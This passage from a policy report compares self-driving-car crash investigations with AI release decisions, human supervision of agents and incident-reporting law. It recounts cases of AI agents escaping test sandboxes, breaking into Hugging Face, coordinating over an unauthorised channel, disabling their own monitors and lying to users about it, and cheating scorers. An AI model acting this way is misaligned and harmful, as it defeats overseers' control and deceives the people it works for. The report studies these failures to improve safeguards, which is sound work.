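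A finding that passes the test still needs evidence from AI systems, since the same mechanism may be weaker or stronger in them. The test also can't uncover dangers that played no part in the crashes, such as a model that behaves well only during evaluations.

Some findings from crash investigations apply only partly to AI models. The rule of recording the date of each fix and counting every recurrence of the harm applies fully to a model that a developer runs on its own computers. If the weights are public, the developer can still count the recurrences it learns about, but it can't make anyone install the fix.

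## What do the crash findings imply for deciding when to release an AI model?

Giving an AI model to more people, or letting it act more freely, usually means doing without some protection it had before. Uber made a change of this kind when it left one person in each test car, and Cruise when it left nobody. The investigators' findings suggest questions for a release review, in which a developer decides whether a model can move to its next stage of use:

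| Question | What went wrong with the cars | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard are we removing or loosening, and what replaces its full capability? | Uber switched off Volvo's braking, and its own system did less | Results for the replacement on every case the old safeguard handled |
| Which failures do we already know about, and what catches them? | Uber trained its drivers for jaywalkers, but its software had no goal for them | A safeguard for each known failure, and a record of it working |
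| What does the system do when it is wrong about its situation? | Cruise's car mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and drove on | Tests with false or missing information |
| What would make us stop, and who can do it? | Cruise kept its service running after the dragging | A written trigger, and a stop that someone has tried out |
| What has to be true before we restart? | Uber's simulation mostly replayed a crash its engineers already understood | Tests that the engineers who made the fix did not design |

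A developer that can't answer one of these questions has a good reason to delay release. Even good answers would not prove a model safe, because some of its failures will be new.

### How developers decide now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in isolated computer environments. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it can't yet count on the model to behave as its developers intend. Employees then use the model for real work outside those environments, with access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training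 or hold back a release if the evidence isn't strong enough.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy that the company is now rewriting, a group of senior staff makes recommendations on safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The policy has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and for a model that reaches "Critical" it also requires such safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating in September 2026, after the company concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

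Uber had no such division of roles. But the word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI's leaders, who also answer for the company's growth, decide how much risk is too much, so an outside check would help. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four independent groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began a pilot in November 2026 to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

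OpenAI has also started to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Even a rough safety case is useful because it lists the assumptions behind a decision, so everyone can see that the decision needs another look if one of them turns out to be false.

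Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in broadly the same way. The developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards once those capabilities reach a set level. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic stopped guaranteeing in February 2026 that it would hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready.

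Anthropic says that its commitment to safe scaling has not changed and that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own review gives some reason to doubt this. It found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These incidents show that Anthropic's isolation of its models had failed too, though not that it should have paused.

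### Safeguards that developers leave off for testing

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the closest AI parallel to Uber's disabled braking. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, in an environment without internet access. Some of the models got out of that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not given these tests the safeguards it applies to its products. It also had a program that monitors the reasoning that models write out as they work, but was not running it on these tests.

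OpenAI had a sensible reason for removing some protections. A model that refuses to hack will score low on a hacking test, and its developer will learn little about what it could do for an attacker. Uber also had real technical reasons for what it switched off, but the NTSB objected that Uber had not fully replaced it. The same objection applies to OpenAI, which was relying heavily on isolation. A monitor that doesn't interfere with the model need not lower its score, so OpenAI could probably have kept one running during the test.

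According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. The company now accepts that overhead for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

OpenAI has published two figures on what the missing safeguards might have done. In a test it built after the incident, the instructions and software it puts around a model in ChatGPT made attacks on computer infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Both figures share the weakness of Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this behaviour. Better evidence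 came on 20 September, when the monitoring caught an agent that had escaped by a different route.

### Safeguards that agents switch off

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told the user it had not done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning an agent trying too hard to finish its task, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the agents as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with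 monitoring off.

These cases resemble Uber's in one respect. A protection was turned off for a reason that made sense for the task, and the system it guarded against kept running without a replacement for that protection.

But people at Uber decided to switch off the Volvo's braking. They knew it was off and had named the safety driver as the backup, so they could have told a reviewer which safeguards were missing. At OpenAI, no person decided to weaken the monitoring, and a reviewer who relied on the release plan would have found it listed as present. Asking the agent would not have been reliable either. The safeguards also had different purposes, since the Volvo's braking protected people on the road from a collision, while OpenAI's monitoring was meant to catch the same agents that weakened it.

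These cases can't show how often agents interfere with monitoring, because OpenAI's disclosure does not include the number of jobs its agents completed without doing so. They still show that a release review has to check the running system as well as the plan. A separate program could confirm that the monitor is on and stop the agent if the monitor is off. Better still, the developer can put the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it.

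OpenAI already does something similar for stopping models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop, as 日本時事新聞 explains. If Control Room itself fails, the output also stops, whereas Uber's action suppression kept the car going by default.

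### Failures the developer already knows about

As Uber did with jaywalkers, OpenAI had information before July that pointed to trouble. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident, through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. As agents kept working on tasks they could not solve, some tried increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks in advance and either removed them or limited how long an agent could keep trying.

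Some failures appear only in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. Doing this after limited internal use is much easier than doing it after a public launch, so a developer should update its list of known failures at every stage of deployment.

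A test for a known failure may also miss it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains the limits of each, including that a model may recognise a test. A reviewer should therefore be wary if the only evidence that a developer has corrected a failure is a better score on a fixed test.

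### When the system is wrong about its situation

In July, some of OpenAI's agents misjudged their situation, as Cruise's robotaxi had. According to OpenAI, most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, in some cases days after finding the answer. The scoring program made no such check, so the continued attacks gained them nothing.

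Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should wait for confirmation, and OpenAI is now similarly training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. This is a good default for most tasks, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them unusable, much as a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine. The developer has to work out in advance where an agent can safely stop.

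People can be wrong about the situation too. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents was working on a training task that involved searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Only the second assumption held:

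| Safeguard | What it should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network restrictions | Keep the agent off the live internet | The agent got through |
| Monitoring | Detect an escape | It flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes |
| Automatic shutdown | End the training run | It failed |
| Staff | Check the alert and stop the run | They began checking 3 minutes after the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours |

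The times come from 日本時事新聞, and the report of the failed shutdown comes from Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failure, but both Forkast and TechSpot relied on OpenAI's account.

A 35-second halt would have saved little of that time unless someone had decided to use it sooner. OpenAI says it now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so it no longer waits for someone to decide. But detection still takes time. Detection within fifteen minutes might have been quick enough in July, when the attack unfolded over several days, but an agent could send a confidential file to the wrong place in seconds. Monitoring therefore can't fully replace isolation, just as an alert driver could not have replaced automatic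 braking in the last second before the Tempe crash.

### The cost of false alarms

AI developers face a trade-off like Uber's when they design filters for dangerous requests, because a strict filter also blocks students, doctors and security engineers with good reasons to ask.

Anthropic measured this trade-off for a set of filters that block help with making weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) report that the first version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it, but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Without a filter, 86% of 10,000 test attacks succeeded, and a revised version reduced that to 4.4%. The revised version increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. A few outsiders got past it in a public trial, but this doesn't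 prove that the revision weakened the filter, because the trial had different participants and rules from the earlier attempts.

A small increase in the refusal rate can affect many people. An increase of 0.38 percentage points adds 3,800 refusals per million conversations. If ten of the million conversations were dangerous and the filter caught them all, it would refuse about 380 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. A product team that hears only from users who were wrongly refused will want to loosen the filter.

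The comparison with cars suggests that developers should often resist loosening a safety filter to reduce false alarms. A needless emergency stop at 45 mph can injure someone, whereas a needless refusal usually wastes a few minutes. Uber therefore had a better reason to worry about false alarms than most AI developers do, at least where the filter guards against mass harm. The argument is weaker where the filter guards against minor harms, and weaker still where a refusal stops someone from fixing a security flaw.

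Unlike Uber, which couldn't control who stepped into the road, AI developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing who gets access. OpenAI gives its most capable security and biology tools only to people it has vetted, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind, and keeps stricter filters for everyone else.

OpenAI handles false alarms from its monitoring differently. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, even though a needless pause wastes expensive computing time. The September run continued for about two and a half hours after the first alert, so staff missed the deadline if OpenAI had put that alert in its most serious category.

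Before loosening a safeguard, a developer should measure both false alarms and missed dangers on the same cases, under the conditions in which the model will be used. Uber's evidence on false alarms came from low speeds and did not meet that standard.

### Expanding in stages

OpenAI and Anthropic give some models to selected partners before releasing them to the public, as Axios notes. This limits the damage if something goes wrong and makes the model easier to withdraw. But a small trial will reveal only common failures. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, and the developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer went straight from the small trial to a million tasks, it should expect about 100 such failures.

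The trial users also have to resemble the later ones, but employees and business partners rarely try to make a model help with a crime. A developer can partly make up for this by paying people to attack the model and releasing it to the public in steps small enough to reverse.

A more serious objection is that the danger may begin before the first release. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that risks emerge during development, when a model could escape control or be stolen. They also warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. The Hugging Face incident supports their argument because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so a review that began at public launch would not have covered it. The car in the Tempe crash was also still in testing.

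The objection is right about when reviews should start, but staged expansion is still useful. OpenAI partly answers the objection by reviewing a model before staff get it and by requiring safeguards during development for models with Critical capabilities. Its policy for complying with AI laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is narrower. It applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. For a model with strong hacking skills, the riskiest step may be the first time it runs with tools, and a developer should review that step as carefully as a launch.

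### When to stop, and when to start again

People who have just seen a failure can usually find a reason to think it won't recur, as Cruise's leaders did after the dragging. A stopping rule written beforehand makes that harder if it specifies a trigger, names someone with the power to act, and does not require that anyone has been hurt. OpenAI's September decision came close to this, because the company stopped the run when an assumption in its safety case proved false and then paused its other work with the most capable models.

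Restarting is harder to get right, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows:

| What OpenAI stopped | What it did before restarting | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, early July | Closed one known weakness and rebuilt an internal service that agents had overloaded | Agents regained internet access by 8 July, then broke into Hugging Face |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks; announced 18 August | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, and extended monitoring | Another agent reached the internet on 20 September |
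| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Closed the gap and added blocks in two independent layers | Training resumed without live internet access |

The July restart was the clearest mistake. OpenAI had treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and restarted before it understood what the agents had been doing. A developer that can't explain a failure can't tell whether it has fixed the cause. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant that was.

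The August pause was more cautious. It followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI restarted some work but kept its largest planned training run on hold so it could test its safeguards on smaller runs first. Yet Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the improvements were not enough. The new escape used a different weakness, as one would expect when engineers fix the weaknesses they know about and a capable agent keeps looking for others.

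In September OpenAI announced that before restarting it would confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again. Setting conditions in advance is better than deciding afterwards what counts as enough, although OpenAI alone judged whether it had met them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. Those attacks are a harder test than replaying the September escape, because the models could look for routes the engineers had not considered.

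The most dependable part of the restart was the decision to train without a live internet connection. This reduces the harm a model can do even if it misbehaves in a new way, much as Uber's 25 mph limit and Waymo's withdrawal from freeways reduce the harm a car can do. The protection ends when employees begin to use a model for real work, so OpenAI's review before that step has to be especially strict.

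## Can people supervise AI agents better than safety drivers supervised cars?

Developers and users often rely on a person to catch a deployed agent's mistakes. In experiments, people have done this badly, even when the agent stopped and waited for their answer. But a company can arrange an agent's work so that much less depends on one person's attention than in Uber's test cars.

### Four supervising jobs

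People supervise agents in four main ways. They approve single actions, such as a command that deletes files. They watch a task as it runs and interrupt it if necessary. They review finished work, such as changes to a program. They also respond to alerts from an automated monitor, usually another AI model that reads the agent's records.

| Job | Time to react | How often something is seriously wrong | Can the person judge it? | Who checks the person? |
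|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in Tempe | Seconds | Rarely | Yes, by watching the road | Uber's managers, seldom |
| Approving single actions | As long as needed, since the agent waits | Rarely | Often not, if the request shows only a command | Usually nobody |
| Watching a running task | Seconds or minutes | Rarely | Only while they can follow the agent | Usually nobody |
| Reviewing finished work | Hours or days | More often | Depends on their skill | Automated tests, sometimes a colleague |
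| Answering alerts | Whatever the monitor's delay leaves | More often, since the monitor selects suspicious cases | Partly, from logs | Nobody has published a test |

Watching a running task is closest to the safety driver's job. Approving single actions looks much safer, because nothing happens until the person answers.

### Approving without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before running most commands. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To measure carelessness, someone has to plant a request that a careful person would refuse and see whether users approve it.

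Anthropic commissioned such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI model that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting real files. Even so, a person who misses six out of seven clearly dangerous commands provides very little protection.

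An independent experiment found a smaller problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually approved 40% of those seven. That includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and some may have welcomed. Without that call, they approved 32%, including requests to read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

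Yan also tested standing rules, which participants set before the simulated day began, and these did worse. Participants could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each kind of action, and they chose to be asked in 81% of cases. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but it does not support the idea that writing the rules makes people stricter.

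Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also more likely than others to approve actions without a close look, for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on developers' descriptions of their own habits.

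Some requests for approval don't show users enough to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

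### Experience changes the job

Users gradually stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

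Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people catch dangers. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and the next most common reason was that the agent was slow or doing too much. A safety driver who took the wheel to change the route would also have been paying attention, but Uber would have learned little about how that driver would respond to a pedestrian.

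Active monitoring is also hard. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people watching an agent operate a website were very attentive, yet many lost track of whether it was working, had stopped or was waiting for them, and many missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Experienced users may also be watching several agents. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. Complacency research suggests that this makes rare failures harder to catch, because people miss far more when monitoring is one of several tasks.

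### When looking is not enough

The Tempe driver would have recognised a pedestrian if she had been watching the road, but someone reviewing an agent's finished work may study it and still miss what is wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

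In 65 of the 71 tasks, they made at least one further check, but many of the checks could not have revealed the defect. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

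The share of hidden defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The defects were planted in small exercises, and real projects are larger and harder to check. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had also delegated fairly small tasks, which made their reviews easier. Lack of skill is likely to become a bigger problem as agents take on work that their users could not do themselves, and paying closer attention won't solve it.

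People sometimes stay attentive when reviewing AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. The longer discussions may mean that reviewers looked more closely, or just that the code was harder to understand.

### Alerts that nobody reads

Automated monitors should make supervision easier by selecting the cases that need attention, but they can select far too many. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, from developers' disclosures, that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. Other AI models filter and summarise the flagged records first, so the people depend on those models much as Uber's managers depended on tips about which cabin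 videos to watch.

Anthropic says that people almost always complete these reviews within a week. That is soon enough to find a pattern of bad behaviour but far too late to stop an action. Even when people look at an urgent alert quickly, they can still be slow to respond. OpenAI's September run continued for about two and a half hours after the first alert.

A serious incident could also produce more alerts than staff can handle. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags arriving at once, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. They acknowledge that staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the companies knows how much faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it gets worse with every agent added.

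### What agents make easier

Most software can wait while a person decides what to do, unlike a car travelling at 44 mph. An agent can pause before a consequential step, work on a copy of the files, or run in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes affect nothing outside. The developer can log every action and often undo it.

These advantages help only if somebody uses them, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that such irreversible actions made up 0.8% (about 8,000) of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. The estimate comes from an AI model that judged each action in isolation, but if it is roughly right, people could check the irreversible actions much more carefully than they could check every action.

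People also seem to think harder about some requests for approval than others. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Many of the rejections were probably about preferences, not safety, but they show that users were reading the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of every action as under strain, and lists alternatives that include reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions. However, an agent may depart from the plan that a person approved.

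### A second reviewer

Uber put a second person back in its cars after the crash. Adding a second person to supervise an AI agent in the same way may help little. If two of Anthropic's testers had independently judged each dangerous command and each had caught 13.6%, together they would have caught only about 25%.

The second reviewer can also be a machine. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having people review AI-written code is a dead end, and that an independent agent should do it, calling on a person only when it is uncertain or the risk is high. Anthropic's experiment supports this for obviously dangerous commands. Its automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding human review raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the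 testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

The automated check does worse when the danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it identified the action as risky but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to clean up old files may not mean the shared copies. The user knows this better than any reviewer, so it is worth asking them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

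The person who reviews an agent's work should also be free to reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that the person approving an agent's output should not benefit from approving it. At Uber, the head of operations both ran the tests and judged whether they were safe. A programmer approving an agent's work before a deadline has a similar conflict of interest.

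### Measuring attention

A camera that detects when a driver looks away is useful because the driver's job is mostly to watch the road. It would be much less useful for monitoring someone reviewing code. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found no reliable difference in eye movements between those who caught a defect and those who missed it.

Time was a better indicator, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in a tool that helped 55 students write code. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke were much more likely to accept the wrong ones,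 but the time they spent looking at suggestions was only weakly related to catching the wrong ones.

A company could use such measures to notice when a reviewer starts approving long changes in seconds. It should not turn them into targets, because a reviewer who must spend five minutes on each change can let the time pass without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers may use the data to judge staff performance.

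### Planted failures

Reviewers need to catch failures, and planting failures for them to find tests whether they do. Airport security already does this by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results they do not know in advance. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same for people who review AI agents. They found no published test of human reviewers at any leading developer, although developers do test their automated monitors.

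Uber used dummies to train its safety drivers, but a driver who does well in training may still stop paying attention after 73 uneventful laps. Tests during ordinary work would reveal that. They might also keep people alert, since people catch more failures when failures are more common. The effect probably fades quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

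Anthropic's experiment planted a failure safely by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. If a reviewer caught 29 such failures in a row, we could be 95% confident that their miss rate was below 10%, but only for the kinds of failure tested. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors can't measure how well people detect errors that nobody thought to plant.

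### Limits on workload

After the crash, Uber cut its safety drivers' shifts to four hours. For someone approving an agent's actions, the number of decisions probably matters more than the hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with each request, and found that sending the reviewer every risky action could be less safe than sending fewer. The paper did not study real reviewers, but its result fits the decline that Anthropic measured over a session.

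A limit alone would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired. The company has to use the time it saves to give people fewer, clearer decisions and explain the likely effects of each action in plain words.

### Stopping when nobody answers

Uber's software delayed braking for a second, partly to give the driver time to take over, and the car kept moving during the delay. An agent should instead treat no reply as a refusal. Claude Code's automated check works roughly this way. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. If it is running with no person to ask, the program shuts down.

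This rule prevents harm only if the check detects the danger before the damage is done. A single harmful action that the check allows will not trigger it. The rule also gives the agent several attempts to find another route before it has to stop. For actions that nobody can undo, a stricter rule would be safer. The agent would wait for a person to respond after the first block, and would not take the action if no one did.

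## What should AI developers report after an incident, and to whom?

When an agent gets past the people and programs supervising it, its developer may be the only one able to find out. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report some incidents, but those laws are mostly about disasters. They would probably not have applied to the best-documented case of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and the government did not hear about it for almost three months.

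### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this kills or injures a person.
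- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures a person.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests meant to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control.

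A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On its form, the office asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized annual summary. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must also report incidents but don't face these penalties.

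New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, which the law firm Davis Polk identifies as the recipient. Before the final amendments, the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote that the 72 hours would run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that the final law kept the 72-hour limit. Lawmakers cut the fines and dropped a requirement for outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's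 office.

New York's deadline is stricter than California's on paper, but a developer that takes a month to decide whether an event qualifies could delay the start of its reporting period by a month. The car-crash order avoids this problem because its deadline runs from notice of a crash, even an unverified one. New York could still fix this through regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to make rules.

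The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives developers that sign it two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

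| | Car-crash order | California | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| Clock starts | On notice from any source, even unverified | On discovering the incident | On learning that the model was involved |
| First report | Five days for a serious crash | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
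| Updates | Monthly, if one of nine fields changes | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report |
| Near misses | Not covered | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Not covered alone; the code asks for data on related ones |
| What the public sees | All but three items that a company may keep confidential | Annual summary without names | No publication required |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

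California's rule on updates is weakest where Cruise failed, in correcting incomplete reports. A developer that learns something new "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to a developer that knew its report was wrong, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

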